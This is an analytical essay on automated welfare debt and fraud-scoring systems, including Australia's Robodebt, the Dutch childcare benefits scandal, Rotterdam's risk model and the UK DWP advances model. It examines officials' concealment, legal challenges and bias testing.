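Before 2015, Centrelink's computers found about 300,000 mismatches a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. A compliance officer read the file, talked to the claimant and could use legal powers to get records from the employer. Robodebt's designers cut most of this work, and the scheme could eventually send 20,000 letters in a week. It began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, the earliest of which had ended four years before.

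The letter gave claimants an income figure and asked them to explain it online. This meant finding payslips up to five years old, perhaps from a café that had since closed, which nobody had told them to keep at the time. The department still had the power to ask employers, but doing so took staff time, which the scheme was meant to save.

Claimants also struggled to get staff to look at evidence the department already had. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist and the minister's office about several faults in the system, including a rule that stopped officers from checking its results against documents claimants or employers had supplied earlier.

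Claimants who did not answer got a debt based on averaged income. In a 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, a much higher share than the budget planners had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but she never received it in writing.

After 28 days the department could begin deducting the debt from a claimant's current benefit. It could take tax refunds from people who had left welfare, and it also used debt collectors. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces evidence about a disability pensioner with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment, even though the case was under review and the file showed that recovery was on hold. Centrelink first suggested that the calls were a scam, then admitted that its computer was making them and that staff could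 not override it.

### Warnings inside the government

The earliest warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed. Lawyers at the social services department, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that a debt based on "smoothing" annual income might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 one of their colleagues advised strongly against the proposal. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary shows that officials in the human services department responded to the advice by removing the words "smoothing" and "averaging" from their draft brief.

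Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the brief in February 2015, when it still noted that the proposal needed a change in the law. The version that went to a Cabinet committee a month later contained an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change. Holmes concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had set out to mislead Cabinet, that Campbell had known the wording was misleading and said nothing, and that Morrison had allowed it to happen by failing to ask an obvious question.

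Staff objected once the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with a supervisor, a help desk and then managers in 2016, and wrote directly to Campbell in January 2017. Holmes found that Campbell had failed to engage with what Taylor wrote.

Several later warnings stayed in draft. In early 2017 the department hired the consultancy PwC, which prepared a critical report, but Campbell decided that PwC should not finish or deliver it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised the social services department that averaging was impermissible, and the department left that advice in draft too. At the commission's hearings, a government lawyer agreed that unfavourable advice was left in draft.

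### The public campaign, the Ombudsman and the Senate

By January 2017 the scheme was a national scandal. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, the main body representing people on low incomes, had written to Alan Tudge, the minister in charge of Centrelink. Tudge fixed some of the practical problems she raised but did nothing about her two basic objections, to averaging and to making claimants disprove their debts. In February the department renamed the scheme and added a manual step before averaging. It also suspended averaging until August for people who had received a first letter but not finished their review. Holmes accepted that Tudge partly wanted a better system, but found that he also wanted to save face.

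Tudge also used information about individual welfare recipients in the media to counter their complaints, which Holmes called an abuse of power. This presumably showed other claimants what might happen to them if they spoke to a reporter.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had begun an inquiry by mid-January 2017. In February the Ombudsman's office asked the social services department about the legal basis for averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, withheld the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman's staff then learned from another document that the original plan had needed legislation, and asked again. This time officials sent the 2014 advice with new advice from early 2017 that contradicted it. They falsely claimed that the human services department had adjusted the scheme to meet the earlier concerns.

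The Ombudsman's staff had the crucial document, but their April 2017 report left the scheme in place. They recommended clearer letters, more help with evidence and a reassessment of debts, and they gave weight to an assurance from the head of the social services department that the scheme was lawful. Complaints had prompted the inquiry, but for the next two years officials cited its report to defend the scheme, which made later complaints easier to dismiss.

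In 2017, a Senate committee found that the scheme was procedurally unfair at every stage and recommended putting it on hold. The committee had no power to compel this, and the scheme continued. A second Senate inquiry, which ran from 2019 to 2022, recommended the royal commission.

### Rulings that nobody else could read

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could review a Centrelink debt afresh and replace the department's decision with its own. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Justice Kyrou, 2024) describes the tribunal's two levels of review.

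| | First tier | Second tier |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | private, with only the claimant present | both sides must take part |
| Decision | unpublished | usually published |
| Who might bring the case | a claimant unhappy with the department's decision | whichever side lost at the first tier |

A claimant who won at the first tier had no reason to appeal. The department could have appealed to the second tier, where decisions usually became public, and from there to the Federal Court. It never did, which kept its defeats out of public view. It cancelled or recalculated that claimant's debt, and other claimants never learned that the argument had worked. First-tier decisions did not bind other tribunal members, who could not easily find out about them anyway.

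Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 first-tier decisions that questioned the use of averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so claimants who challenged averaging won about 79% of the time. Many of the members who questioned averaging did not rule it illegal. They held only that the department had not proved the debt, which was enough to decide the case. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, Holmes found that the 114 decisions, unlike the best-known ruling the other way, had not considered the relevant law. Even so, the department reasoned that it could keep averaging because these decisions showed that the tribunal's members did not all agree.

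The best-known ruling came from Terry Carney, a law professor who had been a tribunal member for almost 40 years. Before deciding a case in March 2017, Carney put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply did not answer two of the questions. Carney ruled that averaging could not legally establish a debt. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, and the department did not appeal or mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's appeals branch, admitted at the commission's hearings that she had never read the ruling.

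Negligence explains only part of this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes Holmes's finding that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. But in May 2018 someone in the department recommended against challenging one decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

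Carney ruled against averaging four more times in 2017. That September he learned by email that the government would not renew his appointment. Holmes did not find enough evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to avoid scrutiny. If it was, it backfired, because leaving gave Carney a voice, in Hirschman's sense, that he had not had as a member. His 2018 article on the illegality of the debts, along with another tribunal ruling, prompted the social services department to consult Clayton Utz.

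After the scheme collapsed, about 381,000 people received refunds, or nearly 900 people for each ruling against averaging. Every successful claimant had received an individual remedy, but the scheme as a whole was not corrected until the matter reached the Federal Court.

### Masterton and Amato

A Federal Court judgment is public, and the government can't treat it as a private matter between itself and one claimant. In February 2019, Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, filed a Federal Court case for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. The department then dropped Masterton's debt, which left the judges little to decide, so the case followed the same pattern as those at the first tier.

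Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato. The department dropped that debt as well, but it had already taken Amato's tax refund, and interest on that money was still in dispute. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders that Amato's debt was not valid, because averaged tax data could not prove that she owed it. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone the same month, nine months after Legal Aid first sued and 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

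In May 2020 the government promised to refund 470,000 debts in full. Christian Porter, who had defended Robodebt as social services minister and was by then attorney-general, conceded that the scheme had no lawful basis. That November the government settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. In total it repaid $746 million and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

### Harm and the language of cheating

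The harm was not only financial. Holmes wrote that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals, and that the government had "traumatised" them "on the off-chance they might owe money". Several people whom the department had accused of owing debts died by suicide, and by July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two whose families saw the scheme as a factor. The department looked into cases only individually and on narrow procedural grounds, and no death led it to review how it was raising debts. It handled tribunal rulings the same way, which let officials treat hundreds of similar cases as unrelated.

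The commission also examined how politicians had talked about welfare. Morrison had presented himself as a "welfare cop", and Tudge's media work stressed "cracking down". Holmes found that there was very little fraud in the welfare system, and that Tudge knew the public was confusing it with accidental overpayment and did not correct the mistake. Schneider and Ingram's theory would predict this shift from portraying recipients as dependent to portraying them as deviant. Holmes urged politicians to permanently stop portraying taxpayers and welfare recipients as opponents.

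### The government's reasons

Ministers and officials did not think of themselves as persecuting the poor. They gave reasons, and some were respectable.

The 2015 budget projected that the scheme would recover $1.5 billion. By September 2019 the government had spent $606 million on it and recovered $785 million, a gain of $179 million. Refunds of $746 million turned that gain into a loss of $567 million, before compensation and legal costs. The loss was partly foreseeable in 2015, because staff had already checked the 20,000 most suspicious files from each year under review and had probably found most of the real overpayments. Holmes concluded that Campbell knew the promised savings were impossible without averaging, which helps to explain why averaging went ahead despite the lawyers' objections.

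Governments should recover genuine overpayments, and a department with hundreds of thousands of unexplained mismatches has reason to want a cheaper way to check them. The department defended its letters by pointing out that about 80% of those sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, but that was too low, because people who never replied were also given debts, whether or not they owed the money. If claimants ignored the letters as often as they did in the pilot, people who never replied could account for as many as three-quarters of those debts.

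Officials repeated that averaging had "always" been part of how they calculated debts and was now a last resort. Holmes found that staff had seldom used it before 2015, and then usually with the claimant's agreement and other information suggesting that the person's income was steady. That was sensible, because averaging gives the right answer for someone on a steady wage. Robodebt applied it to people who had not replied, without other evidence that their income was steady. Even if averaging had been routine, that would not have given officials the legal authority they lacked.

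The department argued that because claimants could correct the figures, it was entitled to rely on the best evidence it had. Holmes answered that this evidence still had to be good enough to prove the debt. The department's argument also assumed that people who did not respond had no corrections to make, but some had moved house, some were ill, and others could not find their payslips.

### What kept it going

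Three explanations compete for the four years that Robodebt lasted: its unlawful design, official concealment, and the claimants' weak political voice.

The scheme probably ended sooner because it was unlawful. Officials had a reason to hide the illegality, but Legal Aid could also use it to challenge the scheme in court. If Parliament had passed a law in 2015 allowing officials to average income, as the government's own lawyers thought necessary, the debts would have been just as false, but Amato would have had no case.

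The evidence is strongest for concealment. Holmes described the Ombudsman's inquiry as one of the best opportunities to end the scheme, but officials thwarted it. The government finally asked the Solicitor-General, its leading barrister, for an opinion in 2019. It got a clear answer in September and ended averaging in November. If the Ombudsman had received an honest account of the 2014 advice and pressed for such an opinion in 2017, the scheme might have ended about two years earlier.

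But officials were hiding the legal advice, while newspapers were widely reporting the false debts. Anyone could do the sum in the table above, and Holmes said it "did not take a genius" to see that averaging would go wrong for people with irregular incomes. It still took a court to stop ministers who knew this. A group with more money or better connections would probably have found a barrister in early 2017. Legal Aid needed nine months, which suggests that the scheme would then have ended around the end of that year.

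Either an honest reply to the Ombudsman or an early lawsuit might have been enough to stop the scheme. Concealment seems to have done more than claimants' weak political voice to prolong it after February 2017. Documents show that concealment worked, while the effect of weak voice is an inference about what richer claimants would have done. Weak voice better explains why concealment was worth trying. Claimants had the press, a national lobby group and parts of the Senate on their side, so they were heard, but they had little power to make officials respond until someone sued on their behalf.

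### Compensation, corruption and new rules

The class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021, included $112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. In 2024 two members of the group, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal. Their reason, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025), was that neither the claimants nor their lawyers had seen important evidence that later reached the royal commission. Concealment had therefore probably reduced the first settlement as well as prolonged the scheme. In September 2025 the government offered a further $475 million, subject to the court's approval (iTnews, *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*). That is more than four times the original compensation and would take the government's loss on the scheme to about $1.15 billion.

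Holding individuals responsible has been slower. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate. More than 1,200 people complained about that decision, and the commission's inspector found that the commissioner should have stood aside because of a close association with one of the six. The commission reopened the matter in February 2025. This time the complaints worked, perhaps because the complainants could write in as ordinary citizens and owed the commission no money.

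In March 2026 the body found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, and referred nobody for prosecution. It attributed Morrison's failure to spot the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, a gentler view than Holmes had taken. The government then released the sealed chapter. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2026), a left-wing outlet, Holmes had faulted Morrison there for not making "obvious" inquiries. A separate investigation of public servants had ended in 2024 with fines and demotions.

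The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Some would give advocates and welfare groups a say before schemes begin, and one was for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Almost three years later, on the day of the corruption findings, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

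The tribunal has changed more. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced it in October 2024. The new tribunal's president must report systemic problems to ministers and publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. A senior panel can issue guidance that other members must consider, and the tribunal can make a department attend. Kyrou thought that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on averaging by March 2017. He acknowledged that a department can still avoid a ruling by settling, though the president could report the problem to ministers anyway.

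Officials do not have to follow a published tribunal decision in other cases. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating debts affected by "income apportionment", another method of spreading earnings across fortnights. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced in October that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law, not the tribunal's.

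## Benefit fraud scoring: suspicion and secrecy

People who received a Robodebt letter could at least dispute the figure in it, but when an agency investigates people because of a risk score, it usually doesn't tell them the score or the reasons for it. If investigators find nothing wrong, these people have lost some time and sleep, and they have no decision to appeal.

Officials may not believe a claimant in this position, and they may also refuse to say why they were suspicious. Someone must first decide which people get a score.

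### Whom governments choose to score

The argument about political voice assumes that governments use automated decision systems disproportionately on people who have little of it. The best-known case for this is *Automating Inequality* (2018), by the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks. She argued that governments try out their most intrusive digital tools in "low-rights environments", where few people expect officials to be open about what they do or to answer for it. Welfare offices are the obvious example.

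One of Eubanks's own cases also suggests a less political explanation. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The model draws heavily on records from public services such as benefits, public drug treatment and jails, and parents who pay for a private therapist or clinic leave no such records. The county could score poor families in more detail simply because it already knew more about them.

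Tax is a better test, because tax offices hold plenty of data on rich people too. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pays the Earned Income Tax Credit, a wage top-up for low-paid workers. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the IRS had audited 1.41% of the credit's recipients the year before, and 1.56% of the richest 1% of taxpayers. Recipients typically earned less than $20,000.

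In 2023, researchers from Stanford, the US Treasury and elsewhere estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, and the researchers traced much of it to the IRS setting its software to look for wrongly claimed credits. If the IRS had instead picked the returns with the most unpaid tax of any kind, it would have audited fewer Black claimants.

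The IRS had practical reasons for its choice. Junior staff can check a credit claim by post, while a rich person's return takes an experienced auditor many hours, as the IRS commissioner told Congress in 2019. The government also estimated that about a quarter of the credit's payments were wrong. These reasons explain why a short-staffed agency audits the poor, but they don't rule out a political explanation, because Congress decides how short-staffed the IRS is.

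The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 information requests to authorities in a dozen European countries. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes welfare fraud detection systems that range from machine learning models to crude spreadsheets. Consulting firms, which often sell these systems, estimate that fraud takes about 5% of benefits spending, while some national audit offices estimate 0.2% to 0.4%.

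None of this proves that governments spare the better-off. Britain's tax office has run a data-matching system, Connect, on taxpayers for more than a decade. A proper test would need an inventory of automated decisions, which nobody seems to have made. Still, the American figures show an agency checking poor people almost as often as the very rich, although a poor person's mistake costs the government far less.

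### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, covering a share of the cost based on their income, and settles up after the year ends. From 2013 it ran applications through a risk model. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. According to a 2021 Amnesty International report, staff got no explanation of the scores, so they had reason to suspect a parent but didn't know why the model had scored the application so high.

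In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator. Staff had also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud, and the tax office had kept records of people's second nationalities that it should have deleted. The authority called these practices unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million.

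The tax office's reading of the law made small errors ruinous. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and the allowance covers €11,000, leaving the parent to pay €1,000. A parent who can prove paying only €900 has proven costs of €11,900, so a proportional reading would put the overpayment at about €92. The tax office demanded all €11,000 back. It also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this all-or-nothing reading for years, until October 2019.

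In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families, all clients of one childminding agency, whose allowance the tax office had stopped. The Ombudsman called their treatment disproportionately harsh and urged the office to compensate the parents. A lawyer at the tax office had given similar advice that spring, in a memo that parliament did not see until 2020. When parents asked for their files, some received many pages that were completely blacked out.

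A small group of persistent people moved the case forward: Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the childminding agency, two members of parliament and a few journalists. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for writing a harsh law and the courts for upholding it. The government resigned the next month. By 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

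An anti-fraud team picked out the 232 families because it was investigating their childminding agency, and Lighthouse Reports notes that it remains unclear how much the model contributed to the scandal. The damage came mostly from what the tax office did to parents after choosing them.

### Disbelief and prejudice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined testimonial injustice as giving a speaker's word less credit than it deserves because of prejudice. An honest mistake about someone's reliability doesn't count. Nor does a well-founded doubt, because on Fricker's account a prejudice is a judgment that resists evidence against it. She also describes a pre-emptive form, in which hearers discount a person's word in advance and so never ask for it.

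Fricker's idea fits the first stage of the Dutch scandal well. The tax office treated foreign nationality as a reason to doubt an application before anyone had spoken to the applicant. The idea also fits how the office labeled people with incomplete paperwork as deliberate wrongdoers.

It fits the repayment demands less well. Under the all-or-nothing reading, a parent with Dutch grandparents and one missing receipt also had to pay everything back, and an official who believed every word the parent said would have reached the same result. The politics of the time also pushed towards harshness. In 2013 the Dutch press had exposed gangs who used Bulgarians to collect benefits they weren't due, and parliament wanted toughness. (That the scandal had a nationality attached to it presumably didn't help later applicants with foreign names.)

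To tell prejudice from ordinary bureaucratic harshness, we would need to compare parents with the same gaps in their paperwork but different backgrounds, and see whether officials accepted one group's explanations more often. I know of no such comparison for the childcare case. There is therefore strong evidence that prejudice affected whom the office checked, but weak evidence that it affected which parents officials believed during the checks.

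### Inside Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and between 2017 and 2021 it used a trained model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of them to investigate. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its code. It later handed over the model too, when court action looked possible. The city refused to release the training data, but then sent it by accident, hidden in a web page of charts.

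The training data described people whom the city had already investigated, with a label of "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The first label covered innocent mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model used 315 inputs, including:

- age, gender, neighbourhood and number of children;
- some 20 measures of language, among them a code for which of 265 languages a person spoke;
- the length of the person's current or last relationship;
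- caseworkers' comments, including some on physical appearance.

The software used these to build 500 small decision trees. Each contained up to nine questions about a person, and each new tree corrected for the errors of the ones before it. Their combined output was a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some only had to show bank statements, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

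Lighthouse Reports tested the model in two ways. The journalists first compared the scores of groups of real people in the data, such as parents and non-parents. Then they copied the dataset, changed one characteristic for everyone in the copy, and scored it again. For example, scoring everyone as a woman and then as a man isolates the effect of gender from other characteristics that tend to go with it. The journalists counted a score as high if it fell in the top tenth of scores in the original data.

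| Group | Chance of a high score, real people | Chance when only this characteristic changes |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement, against those who had | almost 2 times | more than 1.5 times |
| Parents, against the whole dataset | 1.7 times | 1.09 times (one child) |
| Women, against men | slightly higher | 1.25 times |

Being a parent therefore had little effect by itself, and most of the gap came from things that tend to accompany it. Disadvantages had a large effect when combined. When the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, people were more than five times as likely to get a high score as when everyone had the profile of a single Dutch man. Ethnicity alone did not explain the pattern, though, because Turkish speakers were less likely than average to get a high score.

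Age had the largest effect on scores, with younger people scoring higher, and its use looks like the least defensible part of the model. People under 27 made up nearly 7% of the city's claimants, so a representative dataset would have included about 880 of them, but this one included 52.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found irregularities in about 21% of claimants, so if the 50% refers to that rate, 1,000 checks would find about 315 cases with the model and 210 without it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh given those figures. But about 685 of every 1,000 people investigated using the model would still have done nothing wrong, and they would disproportionately be young people, women and people who speak poor Dutch.

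One of them was Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two. The city investigated her repeatedly and found each time that she had done nothing wrong. Continuing to suspect someone after clearing her comes close to Fricker's idea of a judgment that resists evidence, although here no individual may have been prejudiced.

The journalists never received the fraud labels, so they could not tell whether the groups with high scores also broke the rules more often. If those groups did, some of the differences in scores would be what the city intended. Even with the labels, recorded fraud would be an uncertain guide to actual rule-breaking, because some past investigations had targeted particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

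Rotterdam had written code to test for bias but had not used it. The city says it changed the inputs four times, could not remove the bias its own assessments found, and stopped using the model in 2021. Its court of audit had also warned about the language inputs. The scrutiny came more from routine oversight than from complaints, which counts against the idea that such systems go unexamined when claimants are silent. Dutch officials were unusually alert by then because a court had struck down SyRI, a national fraud-detection system, in 2020. Amsterdam later abandoned its own pilot.

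### The British advances model

Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, normally takes about five weeks to arrive. New claimants who can't wait may ask for an advance, which they repay later. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a trained model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent, and sends the riskiest to a member of staff, who approves or declines the payment.

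The department checked the model for fairness in February 2024. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the results through a freedom of information request, and *Revealed* (Booth, 2024) reported them in the Guardian that December. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but officials had blacked out much of the detail. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, readers could not tell which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly, or whether disabled people did better or worse than others.

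Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, then cited evidence from the Public Law Project and concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department promised to publish its analysis, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) followed in July, covering requests from April 2024 to March 2025. In the table, 1 means parity with the comparison group.

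| Group | Compared with | Likelihood that the model flags a request | Likelihood that staff then refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | people reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

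(For people of 66 and over, the figures are 49.24 and 0.23, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

The department counted a result as good when both figures moved in the same direction. By that standard, it was concerned about the results for older claimants and foreigners and promised to retrain the model, but it was satisfied with the results for couples and people reporting an illness.

Economists who study police searches use a different test. If officers apply the same standard to two groups, their searches should find contraband about equally often in both, and a lower success rate suggests that they search one group on weaker evidence. The test is imperfect because it compares average cases rather than borderline ones. By this test, the model treats foreigners and British people alike, but couples fare worst of the groups in the table. Staff refuse flagged couples only about a quarter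 as often as flagged single people, a result the department rated good.

The model can pass this test even if innocent foreign applicants face a higher risk of a check than innocent British applicants. Suppose the model flags 2% of British applicants and staff correctly refuse 30% of those, so 1.4% of British applicants undergo a needless check. On the department's ratios, the model would flag about 4.5% of foreign applicants and staff would refuse 29% of those, so about 3.2% would undergo a needless check, 2.3 times the British rate.

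The department did not analyse race or sex, because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

### The department's case

The department has a reasonable case for both the model and the secrecy. When it put advances online, fraudsters noticed quickly. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found about 100,000 suspect claims worth between £98 million and £147 million in about 18 months. Before the model, every applicant had to attend a face-to-face appointment. Now most honest applicants get their money the same day, and the department says the model finds fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as random checks.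 The department's case for secrecy is that publishing how the model works would show fraudsters which answers to give. A human makes every decision, and the data regulator has looked into algorithms in welfare and found no harm.

#### Would disclosure help fraudsters?

Sir Peter Schofield, then the department's top official, told the committee that publishing too much could help fraudsters, according to the technology news site The Stack. Outside bodies have accepted this argument. In July 2024 the ICO, the data regulator, ruled that the department could withhold details of its anti-fraud models on crime-prevention grounds (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (Central government)*, 2024). A tribunal also dismissed an appeal by Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who wanted the department's assessments of the risks to people's data (National Archives, *Jake Hurfurt v Information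 Commissioner & Anor*).

Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* reports Amnesty's reply that many of the characteristics behind risk scores are fixed, so nobody can change them to cheat. But the department says that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, and someone who invents an applicant can choose the applicant's age, which weakens Amnesty's argument.

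Publishing a list of the model's inputs and their weights would help fraudsters, but publishing how many people it flags each year or how much it costs to run would not. Yet DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the frequency and scale of the model's use as well as how it works. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields, all withheld on the same crime-prevention grounds.

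The department has also undercut its own argument. In July 2025 it published much of what it had hidden in 2024 about how the model treated different age groups, and it kept using the model. In September 2025 the ICO ordered it to disclose a list of the AI tools it planned to put on the register (ICO, 2025). The department had been withholding the list because it intended to publish the information later.

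#### Does a human decide?

Human review is a better safeguard here than in the visa office. Staff don't see a score, and they don't know whether the model sent them a case, because the department mixes in cases from a control group. They therefore have no red grade to defer to, which answers much of the concern about automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a computer tells them.

The safeguard covers the decision to pay but not the choice of whom to check. Honest applicants whom the model flags get their money a median of one day later. That is a small harm for most people, but some wait longer, and someone who asks for an advance may have no food in the house.

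The model could also fall into the kind of feedback loop that critics saw in the visa tool. It learns from past outcomes, and the department counts a flag as correct whenever staff refuse the request, even if the applicant was honest but struggled to explain a complicated tenancy in English.

The savings are also modest. The department told the committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, because staff refused about 7,000 requests. Other controls accounted for most of the reduction in fraud. Neither the fairness assessment nor the register entry gives the number of requests the model flagged, so outsiders can't compare it with the 7,000 refusals to see how often the model was right.

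#### Did the regulator find no harm?

In 2021 Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about councils' use of algorithms, claiming that they had secretly given 540,000 benefit applicants fraud risk scores (Local Government Lawyer, *Campaign group calls for public register of algorithms used by councils*). The ICO held an inquiry, and in January 2023 its deputy commissioner announced that it had found no evidence that algorithms in welfare and social care had harmed claimants or left them financially worse off (Bonner, 2023).

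The department then cited the inquiry in its annual report as finding no evidence of "undue harm". Someone asked the ICO whether it had examined the department's systems, since Bonner's article was mostly about councils. The ICO replied that it had considered relevant systems at the department during the inquiry, but refused to release the letter it had sent the department afterwards (ICO, 2023).

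The ICO consulted software suppliers, 11 councils and the department. Its *Inquiry Closure Record* shows that staff began with the suppliers, used their answers to frame questions for the councils, and reviewed the responses. They used no regulatory powers and left the authorities that had bought the software to decide whether it was necessary. Many suppliers said their products were simple algorithms, not AI. The published parts of the record describe no test of error rates across groups, and a questionnaire would probably not have revealed the disparities that the department found in its own data a year later.

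A second watchdog gives the department somewhat better support. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination in advance claims after the fairness figures were published. It closed the matter in August 2026 with no further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

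### A model for choosing reviews

An advance is a one-off loan, but the department is now testing a model on ongoing Universal Credit claims. In a Targeted Case Review, staff check whether a claimant is getting the right amount, and Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that they may find it is too much or too little. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the department was testing AI to pick claims for these reviews, with staff making all the decisions. Researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

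The case for reviewing claims is strong. The department overpaid £9.5 billion in benefits in 2024–25 and underpaid £4.9 billion, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP follow-up*. A model that found underpaid people would help claimants a great deal. Whether this one does so depends on what the department trains it to look for, and its ministers tend to describe reviews as a measure against fraud and error.

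Members of parliament have also had trouble getting figures. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, an opposition MP, asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many the department had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The reply may be accurate, since a request for an advance is not a claim and a review is not a fraud investigation. It included none of the figures, and news of the live test came four weeks later.

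### What a complainant would need to know

A Romanian care worker in Leicester who is asked extra questions after requesting an advance would have to know that a model was involved before complaining that it singles out foreigners. The department's general privacy policy mentions AI, but the member of staff asking the questions isn't told whether the model referred the case. Withholding this information protects applicants from biased officials, but it also means that neither person can explain why the questions are being asked.

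Claimants would learn little by comparing notes with friends. At the made-up rates above, the model would flag, on average, about one in a group of 20 foreign friends who had all asked for advances, and fewer than one in a group of 20 British friends who had. Nobody could tell that difference from luck. Detecting a disparity of 2.27 to 1 takes thousands of cases, and only the department can see that many.

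The care worker's request would probably succeed, which removes the last way to challenge the model. The register entry says that claimants can appeal payment decisions in the usual way and that there is no separate process for the model. Someone who was paid a day late has no refusal to appeal. The applicants who could best show that the model flags honest people therefore have no formal grounds for complaint.

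Representative bodies can provide some of the missing scrutiny, but it takes persistence. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, examined 51 freedom of information requests to the department about automated fraud detection, all made through one public website. The department fully answered seven and partly answered 24. In four cases it released documents only after the requester had complained to the ICO, and people who had asked for the same information without complaining did not get it. The register offers less recourse, because there is no equivalent route for complaint or enforcement when a department leaves a field blank, as Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall.

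Sometimes a pattern emerges anyway. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, whose benefits the department had suspended while its Risk Review Team examined their claims. The team used data matching, not a trained model, and Osamor could find little public information about it. Each constituent knew only that their own money had stopped, but the pattern became visible because they had all gone to the same MP's office.

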